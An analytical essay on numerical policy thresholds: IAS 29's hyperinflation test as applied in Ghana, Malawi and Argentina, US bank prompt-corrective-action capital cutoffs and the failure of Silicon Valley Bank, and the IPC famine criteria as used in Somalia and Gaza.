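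The effect can be large. *Application Challenges of IAS 29 Financial Reporting in Hyperinflationary Economies* (2025), a presentation from the South African accountants' institute, SAICA, gives the example of a hypothetical South African company that kept 1 million cedis, Ghana's currency, in an interest-bearing account in Ghana throughout 2023. The deposit earned 150,000 cedis in interest. Under IAS 29 the company would also record a loss of 232,000 cedis for the purchasing power the deposit lost as prices rose by 23.2 per cent, leaving an overall loss of 82,000 cedis. US rules instead measure a subsidiary's business in such economies in the parent company's currency. Under those rules the same deposit shows a gain of about 103,000 South African rand, because the interest exceeded the loss on the exchange rate.

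Firms have to decide when a country qualifies. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Assessing Indicators of Hyperinflationary Economies (IAS 29)* (2024), a staff paper for the body that answers questions about international accounting standards, reproduces the test. IAS 29 sets no absolute rate and leaves the decision to judgement, guided by five indicators. Four concern behaviour:

- people keep their wealth in goods or a stable foreign currency;
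- they think of prices in that currency;
- sellers on credit charge extra for the value that money will lose before payment;
- wages, interest rates and prices follow a price index.

The fifth is that inflation over three years "is approaching, or exceeds, 100%". Because inflation compounds, about 26 per cent a year is enough to reach 100 per cent (1.26³ ≈ 2).

In 2015 a group of Latin American standard-setters asked for a much lower threshold of 26 per cent over three years, or 8 per cent a year. The International Accounting Standards Board declined. Its research had suggested that the lower threshold would probably cover 74 jurisdictions instead of 37.

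Under the US rule, an economy with a three-year inflation rate above 100 per cent "shall be considered highly inflationary in all instances" (quoted in Deloitte's *Developments Related to Determining Whether Argentina’s Economy Should Be Considered Highly Inflationary*), even if inflation is forecast to fall. Below 100 per cent, firms have to consider the trend and other economic factors, so they can still classify an economy at 95 per cent as highly inflationary.

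The rules also take effect at different times. US firms change their accounts from the next reporting period, while firms that use IAS 29 go back to the beginning of the period in which they identify hyperinflation. The International Practices Task Force, a committee of the US audit profession, monitors inflation rates for firms that use the US rule, but firms that use IAS 29 often consult its work as well.

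### Ghana from 2021 to 2025

Prices in Ghana rose by 12.6 per cent during 2021, 54.1 per cent during 2022 and 23.2 per cent during 2023. The three-year rate comes from multiplying the yearly increases:

1.126 × 1.541 × 1.232 = 2.138, or 113.8 per cent

An alternative is to compare the average price level of each year with that of the year before. On that basis the yearly rates were 10.0, 31.9 and 40.5 per cent:

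1.100 × 1.319 × 1.405 = 2.038, or 103.8 per cent

Both results were above 100, and the four largest international audit firms concluded that companies in Ghana should apply IAS 29 to their 2023 accounts. The Institute of Chartered Accountants, Ghana (ICAG), which regulates the profession there, disagreed. Its *Directive to Accountants in Business and Accountants in Practice* declared that the standard did not apply and threatened sanctions against accountants who used it.

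ICAG argued partly that the total reflected a spike of about three months in late 2022, and that inflation had fallen throughout 2023. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected inflation of 15 per cent for 2024. ICAG also reviewed the other four indicators. It reported that 90 per cent of price quotes were in cedis and found no widespread new linking of wages to the dollar. Retailers had added a margin for expected inflation, but only for about five months.

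ICAG also pointed out that private bank deposits had grown by 45 per cent in the year to June 2023. Most of this growth reflected inflation, as average prices were about 40 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2022. Still, deposits had not shrunk in real terms, as they would have if people had been fleeing the currency.

ICAG's use of the economic literature was much weaker. It wrote that Ghana had been in hyperinflation by Cagan's definition from November 2022 to February 2023. Prices in those months were more than 50 per cent higher than a *year* earlier, but Cagan's threshold is a rise of 50 per cent in a *month*. An annual rate of 54.1 per cent is about 3.7 per cent a month. ICAG also reported that Saboin-García defines hyperinflation as 50 to 500 per cent a year, but he uses that range for the phase before hyperinflation.

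But ICAG was right that the three-year total is a weak indicator of current inflation. The table shows the same multiplication for each year, using ICAG's figures.

| End of year | Inflation during the year | Three-year rate, year-end prices | Three-year rate, annual averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.6% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 91.6% | 59.5% |
| 2023 | 23.2% | 113.8% | 103.8% |
| 2024 | 23.8% | 135.0% | 127% |
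| 2025 | 5.4% | 60.8% | 97.6% |

At the end of 2022, when inflation was at its worst, neither measure had reached 100 per cent. Both peaked two years later, when inflation was less than half as high, because the three-year period still included 2022. A strict threshold of 100 per cent would therefore have triggered action too late for the 2022 accounts, which most needed correcting. The word "approaching" in IAS 29 gives some protection against this, since 91.6 per cent could reasonably count as approaching 100. But ICAG's reliance on a forecast was also risky. Inflation in 2024 was 23.8 per cent, not the expected 15, and did not fall until 2025. Under the US rule, a forecast cannot justify ignoring a rate above 100 per cent.

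By the end of 2025 the two methods gave very different answers. In its directive of February 2026, ICAG set out both. Year-end inflation was 23.2, 23.8 and 5.4 per cent:

1.232 × 1.238 × 1.054 = 1.608, or 60.8 per cent

Average inflation was 40.3 (slightly revised), 22.9 and 14.6 per cent:

1.403 × 1.229 × 1.146 = 1.976, or 97.6 per cent

Both calculations use the same prices. The first compares December 2025 with December 2022, when most of the spike had already happened. The second compares the average price level of 2025 with that of 2022, and it includes most of the spike because much of 2022 came before it. For the same reason, the year-end measure had given an earlier warning when inflation was rising.

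IAS 29 does not specify which method to use. ICAG acknowledged that 97.6 per cent "is approaching 100%" but again ruled that the standard did not apply. This time the decision is easy to defend, because prices had risen by only 5.4 per cent over the year and a restatement would have been a false alarm. EY's April 2026 review does not list Ghana among the hyperinflationary economies or those to watch.

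### Malawi and the request for clarification

Malawi's accountants' institute, ICAM, reached the same conclusion as Ghana's, although the trend supported it less. Mlanjira (2025), in *ICAM still maintains that Malawi does not meet the full criteria*, reports that the three-year rate rose from 112 per cent in November 2024 to 118 per cent in March 2025. ICAM nevertheless held that the economy was not hyperinflationary, because sellers still quoted most prices in kwacha, the local currency, and wages did not follow the price index. It acknowledged that a long shortage of foreign currency had pushed people into the parallel market. EY disagrees with ICAM and lists Malawi as hyperinflationary, with a rate of 113 per cent in March 2026.

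EY doesn't apply a strict cutoff either. In early 2026, the three-year inflation rate was 96 per cent in Nigeria and 93 per cent in Haiti, according to national figures, yet EY classes only Haiti as hyperinflationary. Haiti was already on EY's list, its prices had risen by 22 per cent over the previous year compared with 15 per cent in Nigeria, and the IMF expected its three-year rate to be back above 100 per cent by September. EY's approach resembles a trigger with separate levels for starting and stopping, but those levels aren't written down.

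In 2024 a company with operations in 20 African countries complained to the IFRS Interpretations Committee that audit firms focused on the 100 per cent figure while national bodies such as ICAG weighed all five indicators, so a multinational group could face contradictory instructions. It asked whether firms must consider every indicator even after one is met, whether they should consider indicators that the standard does not list, and whether a parent company and its subsidiary must reach the same conclusion.

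The committee's staff surveyed standard-setters, securities regulators and accounting firms, and received 13 replies. All of them said that people consider several indicators. Almost all had also seen the three-year inflation rate given more weight in some situations, partly because auditors can verify it and because the other indicators are often inconclusive. Two respondents had seen people use the behavioural indicators to argue that an economy with a three-year rate above 100 per cent was not hyperinflationary. Most had seen a foreign parent company apply IAS 29 to a subsidiary that did not apply it in its own local accounts, usually because of local law.

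The staff concluded that people understood the standard in much the same way, and recommended against changing it. EY reports that the committee published a decision to the same effect in July 2025. The decision confirms that reaching 100 per cent does not by itself decide whether an economy is hyperinflationary under IAS 29. It would not have resolved the dispute in Ghana, where both sides could say they had looked at all five indicators but disagreed about how much the number should count against the other four. The staff expressly set that question aside in their paper.

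### Argentina's price index

Ghana and its critics agreed on the inflation figures, whereas Argentina's government falsified them. *Argentina’s 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026) reports that between 2007 and 2013 the government dismissed technical staff at INDEC, the national statistics agency, and replaced them with political allies. It also threatened independent forecasters with fines and prosecution. The IMF formally censured Argentina over its data in February 2013 and did not lift the censure until November 2016.

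Debre describes the government's falsified figures as an attempt to conceal a mounting economic crisis. The government does not seem to have been gaming this threshold, unlike the French employers who under-reported their staff. But accountants relied on the same index, so the false figures distorted their test too. Deloitte gives the official rates for 2012, 2013 and 2014 as 11, 11 and 24 per cent, which compound to 53 per cent, far below the 100 per cent threshold. If true inflation had been 25 per cent in each of the first two years, the three-year rate would have been 94 per cent even with the official figure for 2014, close enough to 100 to count as "approaching" it.

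Honest statistics did not repair the test straight away. A new government took office in December 2015, judged the existing index flawed and suspended publication while it reviewed the methods. Nobody corrected the earlier years, and there was no national consumer index at all for some months. To calculate a three-year rate for September 2016, accountants had to join several indices together, and the result depended on which ones they chose:

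| Index used | September 2016 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer indices, with the city of Buenos Aires filling the gap | 100.2% | 104.2% |
| The same, with San Luis province filling the gap | 98.3% | 102.2% |
| National wholesale prices | 93.5% | 90.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the index used for November 2015 to April 2016. Both include a few months of the censured data from 2013 and almost two years of the index that the new government had rejected. If those figures were too low, the true rate was higher than the rate in either row.

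Under the US rule, companies can use judgement when the result is 98.3 per cent but not when it is 100.2. In late December 2016 several US accounting firms argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that companies need not treat Argentina as highly inflationary that quarter, and the SEC's staff did not object. There were some grounds for this, as wholesale prices were the only series that covered the whole country consistently, and the rate based on them was below 100 per cent and falling. But the rule's main advantage is that it can be applied from the number alone, and here accountants first had to decide which number to use. The falsification had first kept the official rate far below the threshold, and then left no reliable way of telling whether Argentina had crossed it.

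A milder version of the problem returned in February 2026. INDEC still calculates inflation from what households bought in 2004, when they bought more DVDs and landlines and subsidies kept electricity cheap. The government postponed a revised index just before INDEC was due to introduce it, and the head of the agency resigned. Economists told Debre that the old index understates inflation, but they did not accuse the government of tampering. One consultant said January's monthly figure of 2.9 per cent was too high for anyone to claim manipulation.

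For now the postponement makes no difference to accountants, because Argentina's three-year rate was 702 per cent in March 2026. But by the end of 2027 the years of extreme inflation will have dropped out of the calculation. Prices rose by 31 per cent in 2025, and the IMF forecasts 25 per cent for 2026 and 13 per cent for 2027, which compound to 85 per cent over the three years. An index that ran three percentage points higher in each of those years would give 99 per cent.

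## Bank capital ratios that oblige supervisors to act

IAS 29 leaves the final decision to accountants' judgement. In 1991 the US Congress instead obliged supervisors to act on failing banks, because supervisors who were free to choose had waited too long. According to *Bank Regulation* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a record 1,020 savings institutions failed between 1980 and 1990, which cost the fund that insured their deposits about $100 billion.

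Deposit insurance makes it expensive to delay closing a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts. Insured depositors have little reason to leave, so the bank can stay open, keep lending and lose more money, and the insurer pays when it finally closes. Supervisors may still put off closing it in the hope that it will recover. The 1991 law tried to limit this delay, known as forbearance, through a system called *prompt corrective action*, which sorts insured banks into five categories by their capital and requires stronger measures in each lower category.

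### The five categories

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded values and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million of loans and $92 million of deposits has $8 million of capital, or a capital ratio of 8 per cent. If it writes off $5 million of loans, it has $3 million of capital and $95 million of assets, so the ratio falls to 3.2 per cent. Another $3 million of losses would leave the owners with nothing, and depositors or their insurer would bear any losses beyond that.

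The rule uses several versions of this ratio. The leverage ratio divides capital by all assets. The risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US Treasury bond counts as zero. The ratios also use different definitions of capital. The narrowest, common equity tier 1, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some kinds of preferred stock, and total capital adds weaker items such as certain long-term debts.

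| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1, risk-based | Common equity tier 1, risk-based | Leverage (Tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
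| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Regulators adopted these cutoffs in 2013. The earlier rules, set out in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), had Tier 1 cutoffs of 6, 4 and 3 per cent instead of 8, 6 and 4, and no separate test for common equity. A bank has to pass every test to stay in the top two categories, so a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent makes it undercapitalised even if its other ratios are sound.

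A well-capitalised bank faces no special restrictions. An adequately capitalised one needs permission to take brokered deposits, which agents place with whichever bank pays the most interest. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, and its supervisor must review the plan and monitor the results. If a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the supervisor must take further action, such as making it sell shares or dismiss directors. Supervisors must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. They can take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund, agrees that it would better limit the fund's losses, and both document the reasons.

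Supervisors can also act earlier. After a hearing, they can treat an unsafe bank as if it were in a lower capital category, but they cannot put it in the lowest one unless its tangible equity has fallen to 2 per cent.

### Why capital falls late

Capital is one of the last figures in a bank's accounts to show trouble. Suppose a bank lends carelessly to property developers during a boom. An examiner may notice this, but no ratio measures it. Later some developers stop paying, and the bank has to set money aside for the expected losses, which reduces its earnings. Its capital starts to shrink only when the losses exceed its other income. Managers estimate how much to set aside, so they can delay the fall in capital by being optimistic about the losses.

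GAO tested several warning signs on banks that failed between 2006 and 2010 and on healthy peers. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's share of bad loans raised its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. The same increase in capital cut the chance by 2.7 percentage points, almost to zero, but capital was much less useful for longer forecasts. In a version of the model that included supervisors' ratings, moving from a one-year to a two-year forecast cut the coefficient on capital by more than two-thirds and raised the one on bad loans by three-quarters. The two-year model also fitted the data only about half as well, so earlier warnings meant more errors.

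Accounting rules cause a further delay. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4 per cent. A bank that says it will hold the bond until it matures may still record it at $100, because the borrower will repay the full amount. This is reasonable as long as the bank can wait. If depositors want their money sooner, the bank has to sell at $80, and the whole loss enters its capital ratio at once.

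### What happened to 569 banks

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO traced all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of the period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without ever appearing in the lower categories.

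GAO found that the median loss to the fund was 27.7 per cent of assets for the 270 failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1 per cent for the 25 that had not. After GAO allowed for the quality of the banks' assets and the size of their deposits, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If the effect was real, the process saved between $10 million and $29 million at a bank of average size.

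This comparison does not measure everything the rule achieved. All the banks in it were subject to the rule, and one group is very small. The comparison also leaves out the 46 banks that disappeared at little cost, some of which may have looked for a buyer because they faced closure.

The size of the losses is stronger evidence against the rule. If a bank's assets are worth what its accounts record, a supervisor who closes it when its capital is 2 per cent of assets can repay every depositor. A loss of 27.7 per cent of assets implies the assets fetched roughly 30 per cent less than their recorded value. Legal costs and forced sales in a depressed market explain part of that gap, but many of these banks had probably been insolvent well before their ratios showed it.

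The ratios also fell too fast for a system that relies on quarterly accounts. Forty per cent of the 270 banks skipped the first stage and were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the rule first applied to them. Nearly half failed after no more than two quarters in the lower categories. Regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for such a sharp downturn, but an insurance fund most needs protection in such downturns.

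Supervisors had usually noticed trouble long before a bank failed. GAO checked 252 of the banks that failed from 2008 onwards and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing did not oblige anyone to act, and among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. For later failures the share fell to about 22 per cent. These figures cover only banks that failed, so they do not show how many sound banks were on the same lists and would have faced needless action if listing had been a trigger.

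GAO also surveyed experts on whether to change the system. Of the 29 who replied, 23 wanted to modify it and one wanted to leave it unchanged; the others preferred to supplement, replace or abolish it. About half of the respondents worked for regulators, so some of the dissatisfaction came from inside the agencies.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $56 billion at the end of 2018 to $209 billion four years later, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Over those years, uninsured deposits equalled 70 to 80 per cent of its assets, about twice the usual share at similar banks. Uninsured depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

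GAO reconstructed what the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, found and did. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, overall and in specific areas such as liquidity, a bank's ability to pay depositors when they ask for their cash.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Examiners warn that funding is concentrated and could leave at short notice, but rate liquidity 1 |
| August 2021 | A review finds "foundational shortcomings" in liquidity planning and leads to six formal findings |
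| May 2022 | A second review criticises risk management and leads to three more; supervisors give the bank seven extra months to resolve an earlier one |
| June 2022 | Supervisors lower the overall rating from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2 |
| August 2022 | The Federal Reserve announces to the bank that it will seek an informal, non-public agreement |
| November 2022 | Supervisors tell the bank that its interest-rate simulations are unreliable |
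| 8 March 2023 | SVB reports a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and plans to raise $2.25 billion of capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors ask to withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB expects requests for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes it |

The Federal Reserve was still working on the August agreement when SVB failed, and prompt corrective action played no part. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for companies of its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

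This ratio omitted the fall in the value of the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. By the end of 2022 those bonds were worth over $15 billion less than their recorded value, a shortfall equal to 89 per cent of the bank's common equity. Deducting the shortfall from equity of about $17 billion, and ignoring tax, leaves about $2 billion of equity and $194 billion of assets. The resulting ratio of about 1 per cent would have put SVB below the 2 per cent line for closure instead of in the top category.

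But deducting the losses would have helped only if it had forced action months earlier. Raising capital is the main remedy under the rule, and SVB's announcement that it needed more helped set off the run. Over two days, the bank received or expected withdrawal requests worth about 80 per cent of its year-end deposits. A 90-day deadline for closure is of little use when depositors withdraw money that quickly.

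Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. It too had been in the top capital category, with a common equity ratio of 10 per cent at the end of 2022. Its supervisor, the FDIC, had lowered its liquidity rating to 3 in 2019. Some recommendations that the FDIC made in 2018, on stress tests and emergency funding, were still unresolved when the bank closed. On 11 March 2023, the day before the failure, the FDIC told Signature that it intended to take formal enforcement action.

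In March 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion. About $19.2 billion of this came from protecting uninsured depositors, which officials did to stop the run from spreading. The FDIC has to recover that part through a special charge on banks.

### How banks respond to the cutoffs

FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rule requires to avoid its penalties. This is useful because the extra capital absorbs losses. But a bank can also improve its ratio without becoming safer, by underestimating its loan losses or choosing assets whose risk weights are too low for their actual risk. Long-term government bonds, for example, count as risk-free in the risk-based ratios, although their prices fall when interest rates rise.

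Petrou (2023), in a memo to clients of the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, argued that this was how SVB, Signature and a third bank, Silvergate, stayed "well" capitalised until they collapsed, and that each had "arbitraged the capital rules". She gave no figures, and SVB's record does not prove intent, since a bank might buy long-term bonds for the higher income. In GAO's survey, 23 of 28 experts agreed that the measurement of capital is subjective, which shows that banks can manage the ratio but not how many do. Gaming is harder to demonstrate here than among French employers, because researchers could check the employers' declared headcounts against payroll records, whereas many bank loans have no market price to check against.

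### Triggers that do not depend on capital

Since 1991, GAO has recommended that measures other than capital also oblige supervisors to act. Experts in its 2011 survey favoured measures of asset quality and lending concentration. Another option is to combine several signs in one score. In early 2008, GAO's model put the average probability of failure over the next year at about 20 per cent for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks.

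If such estimates are accurate, four out of five banks with a score of 20 per cent will survive the year. By the cost-loss rule, intervention is still worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the loss it averts. Demanding a recovery plan may well meet that condition, but closing the bank would not. This kind of score is therefore better suited to triggering mild measures early than to replacing the final cutoff.

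FDIC officials accepted that non-capital triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023 and would cost little to introduce. They objected that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see some triggers as limits on lending. SVB lends some support to the first objection, because supervisors rated its asset quality 2, or satisfactory, every year from 2018 to 2022. The trigger that experts liked best in 2011 would therefore probably have missed it. Its most dangerous concentration was among its depositors rather than its borrowers. A limit on uninsured deposits might have caught both SVB and Signature as early as 2018, though that measure is easy to choose in hindsight.

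Complexity is another objection. In the 1990s regulators tried to build loan concentration into the capital rules and gave up because they could not find a reliable way to measure it. A limit that suits a large city bank may also make no sense for a rural one that lends mostly to farmers. Federal Reserve officials added that fixed criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new risks.

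Congress has twice told regulators to use other measures in addition to capital. The 1991 law called for numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, but in 1994 Congress made those numbers optional and gave supervisors wide discretion over enforcement. GAO found that the FDIC used this part of the law to escalate a concern only three times between January 2018 and early 2024, and the Federal Reserve told GAO that it had not used it that way at all. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large bank holding companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it.

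In August 2023 the FDIC adopted a different kind of trigger, based on how long a problem remains unsolved. If a bank has not corrected a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement action and justify in writing any decision against it. This approach doesn't require regulators to predict which ratio will matter in the next crisis. It would have forced a decision about Signature Bank as early as 2019, though not necessarily the right one. The FDIC has said it intends to make escalation the expected course. However, examiners may become slower to record a finding if they know it will lead to enforcement.

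Regulators defend the existing rule mainly because it limits delay once a bank's capital has fallen. They told GAO that it gives state supervisors a procedure for closing banks when those supervisors are under pressure to wait, and that the 90-day period gives potential buyers time to study a bank, which leads to higher bids. Of the 28 experts who answered the question, 23 thought the rule helped to close banks before insolvency, and 16 thought it reduced forbearance. The losses of 2008 to 2010 are evidence against the first opinion, at least if a bank is insolvent when its assets would sell for less than it owes. The second is more plausible, because a supervisor who wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open must get the FDIC's agreement and record the reasons.

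The higher cutoffs of 2013 made the rule stricter, but it still depended on capital. In *After 2023 Bank Failures—Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* (2025), GAO repeated its call for non-capital triggers and urged the Federal Reserve to finish the early-intervention rule. Congress had taken no action on non-capital triggers by February 2026, according to the recommendations page for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its examiners should move from criticism to enforcement.

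## Famine declarations and their three numerical tests

Governments, UN agencies and charities compare food crises using a scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Food analysts developed it in Somalia in 2004 and now use it in more than 30 countries. One of its three tests for famine is the death rate, which rises late in a famine, just as a bank's capital falls late in a banking crisis. The death rate can also be harder to measure, because supervisors can read a bank's capital in its accounts, but in a war there may be nobody to count the dead.

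### How the three tests combine

The scale has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. According to IPC (2024), an area is in famine, or Phase 5, when:

- at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, or dangerously thin;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

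An area has to pass all three tests, so analysts cannot confirm a famine until it passes the slowest one. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare but makes it easy to miss a real famine. If each test independently detects 80 per cent of famines and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, requiring all three would detect only about half of famines. Requiring any two would detect about 90 per cent, but false alarms would rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 3 per cent.

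The IPC classifies an area as "famine with solid evidence" when there is clear evidence that it has passed the thresholds for all three tests. It uses "famine with reasonable evidence" when there is clear evidence for two and analysts judge from everything else known that the area has probably passed the third. The IPC used to call this second classification "famine likely". Luca Russo, who chaired the IPC's steering committee, said in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023) that the old label caused confusion and that donors responded slowly when analysts used it for South Sudan.

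The tests apply to areas, but a household can be in Phase 5 even if its area is not in famine. A famine declaration is therefore a poor guide to how many people are starving. In March 2024, about 677,000 people in Gaza, or 30 per cent of the population, were in Phase 5, according to a table of famine reviews by the World Peace Foundation (2024), a research institute. Analysts projected a famine there but did not confirm one. South Sudan had a confirmed famine in 2017, with about 80,000 people in Phase 5.

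When analysts suspect a famine, a small group of independent experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks their work. The government or the UN then makes the declaration. Governments often lead the original analysis too. *Five levels of famine prevention* calls this problematic at times because governments have a stake in the result. Edwards reports a claim by Mark Lowcock, a former UN humanitarian chief, that a declaration for Tigray in Ethiopia was blocked while he was in office, though others dispute this.

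A famine declaration does not legally oblige any government to send food or let it in, but it does attract money. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning service, told Edwards that using the word "famine" draws resources to one area and away from others.

### Why the death rate comes last

Families who run short of food usually eat less and sell what they own long before anyone dies. Suppose a poor rural region of a million people normally has 30 deaths a day. The famine threshold for deaths in a region that size is 200 a day. If daily deaths double every month, they reach the threshold in about 2.7 months, after about 4,900 more people than usual have died. Analysts still have to run a survey and have it reviewed, and aid agencies have to deliver food. The IPC acknowledges that any response to a declaration will be late, because "many people will have died" by then.

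Analysts can declare a famine only on current evidence, but they can project one if conditions are likely to pass the thresholds later (FEWS NET, 2024). They can also report a "risk of famine", which describes a realistic worst case. Neither warning has the same standing with donors as a declaration.

### Somalia in 2011

The rains failed in Somalia in late 2010, and forecasters' warnings grew more urgent in early 2011. *Famine in Somalia*, an account of the evidence for the famine declaration, describes 16 surveys of malnutrition and deaths in the south that July. Malnutrition was above 30 per cent in 11 of the 16, but the death rate had passed its threshold in only five. On 20 July the UN declared famine in parts of the south, the first in Somalia since 1991–92.

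In at least six of the surveyed locations, malnutrition had reached famine level but the death rate had not. Without the death test, the declaration would have covered more places and probably come sooner. It came in the same month as the surveys, so most of the delay was from waiting for the death rate to reach famine level.

*Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* reports that a study for the UN later attributed about 256,000 deaths between 2010 and 2012 to the food crisis, roughly half of them among children under five. Edwards reports that half of the victims had died before the declaration. Donors gave much more money after it than before, and the analysts who had assembled the evidence asked why strong early warnings had not led to an earlier, better-funded response.

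An earlier declaration would not have saved everyone, because armed conflict also limited where aid agencies could work. But Somalia's next major drought suggests that donors can respond without a declaration. Analysts projected a famine in January 2017, and *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* describes the response as more proactive than in the previous crisis. The World Peace Foundation (2025) table still lists Somalia's 2017 entry as a projection.

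### Gaza in August 2025

Israel imposed an almost total blockade on aid to Gaza from early March to mid-May 2025 (The Korea Times, *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile*, 2026). On 22 August, the Famine Review Committee concluded with reasonable evidence that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It was the first confirmed famine in the Middle East.

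Analysts prefer to measure malnutrition by comparing the weight of each child in a random sample with the normal weight for that child's height. Nobody had been able to run such a survey in Gaza during the war, so the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) relied on screenings in which health workers measured children's upper arms with a tape. This method usually finds fewer malnourished children, so the IPC sets a cutoff of 15 per cent for it instead of 30. A result above 15 per cent can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts must use other evidence to decide which.

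The committee checked the cutoff against surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East, in which the median malnutrition rate was 1.9 times as high by weight-for-height as by arm circumference. At that ratio, 15 per cent by arm circumference corresponds to about 28.5 per cent by weight-for-height. In Gaza Governorate, the rate had passed 15 per cent and was doubling about every four weeks. At that pace, malnutrition would rise by more than half during the 18 days the committee's review took.

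The evidence on deaths was much weaker. No survey covered the weeks in question. By 15 August Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, and the recent average was six a day. The committee argued that this count missed people who died at home and patients who died of injuries or disease because hunger had weakened them. It inferred that the true rate had passed the threshold. The analysts who prepared the case could not reach a conclusion on deaths.

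The committee thought conditions in neighbouring North Gaza were similar to or worse than those in Gaza City, but it had too little evidence to classify the area.

### The Israeli objection and the replies

The Israeli government disputed all three tests in *Politics Disguised as Science*, published in September 2025 by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the military body that oversees aid to Gaza.

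| Test | Committee's evidence for Gaza Governorate | Israeli objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of food, 20% of households | 36% reported very severe hunger in July | Another survey gave 12% |
| Acute malnutrition, 15% by arm circumference | Above 15% and doubling about every four weeks | The full July data gave 12.2%, and the cutoff should be about 23% |
| Deaths, 2 per 10,000 a day | Inferred from malnutrition, disease and the collapse of health care | Famine would mean 100–200 deaths a day, far more than anyone had recorded |

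Israel's government also objected that many of the measured children were in hospitals or feeding programmes, that food prices had fallen sharply since late July, and that some committee members were politically biased. It did not deny that civilians faced hardship. Because "reasonable evidence" requires clear results on two tests, the classification would fail if Israel were right about either hunger or malnutrition.

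The proposed cutoff of 23 per cent is based on Israel's estimate that the ratio between the two measures is about 1.3 instead of 1.9. Both estimates use the same regional data, but different ways of calculating the ratio can produce such a gap. Suppose three surveys find malnutrition rates of 3, 6 and 8 per cent by weight-for-height, and 3, 5 and 2 per cent by arm circumference. The medians are 6 and 3, a ratio of 2. But the ratios within each survey are 1, 1.2 and 4, and their median is 1.2. The committee had only nine surveys, and it later acknowledged that other methods could give somewhat different results.

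Even so, a malnutrition rate that doubles every four weeks would go from 15 to 23 per cent in about two and a half weeks. Whether the rate was growing that fast matters more than which cutoff is right. It also affects how to read the July average of 12.2 per cent, because if the rate was doubling every four weeks, it would have been above 17 per cent by the end of the month. Israel argued that there had been no such growth, citing tables in the committee's annex that showed roughly the same rate in both halves of July.

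According to the Israeli document, the committee replied on 30 August that its charts used a larger dataset, received on 12 August, rather than those tables. COGAT and the ministry responded that the larger dataset included samples previously excluded for poor quality, and that someone had changed the dates of the largest sample in a way that exaggerated the rise.

The IPC Famine Review Committee defended its work again on 19 December 2025 in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses*. It explained that totals from the malnutrition database depend on the download date because aid agencies keep adding records, and that it had asked for half-monthly figures because conditions were changing fast. It maintained that the resulting differences were minor and changed none of its classifications.

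The committee also argued that the screenings probably understated malnutrition, because they usually leave out children already in treatment and because many of the children measured were receiving extra food. It accepted that parents may be more likely to bring in thin children, which would raise the rate, but judged that the other effects were stronger. Without a random survey, neither side could show how large the overall bias was.

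The committee had better evidence against the charge that it chose the 15 per cent cutoff to get a famine finding. It had used the cutoff in Gaza since March 2024, and four of its five reviews there had not put malnutrition in Phase 5. *Anatomy of a famine* applies the same cutoff to Ayod County, South Sudan, in 2017. Screenings there found malnutrition rates of 26 to 34 per cent, which would have passed Israel's cutoff too.

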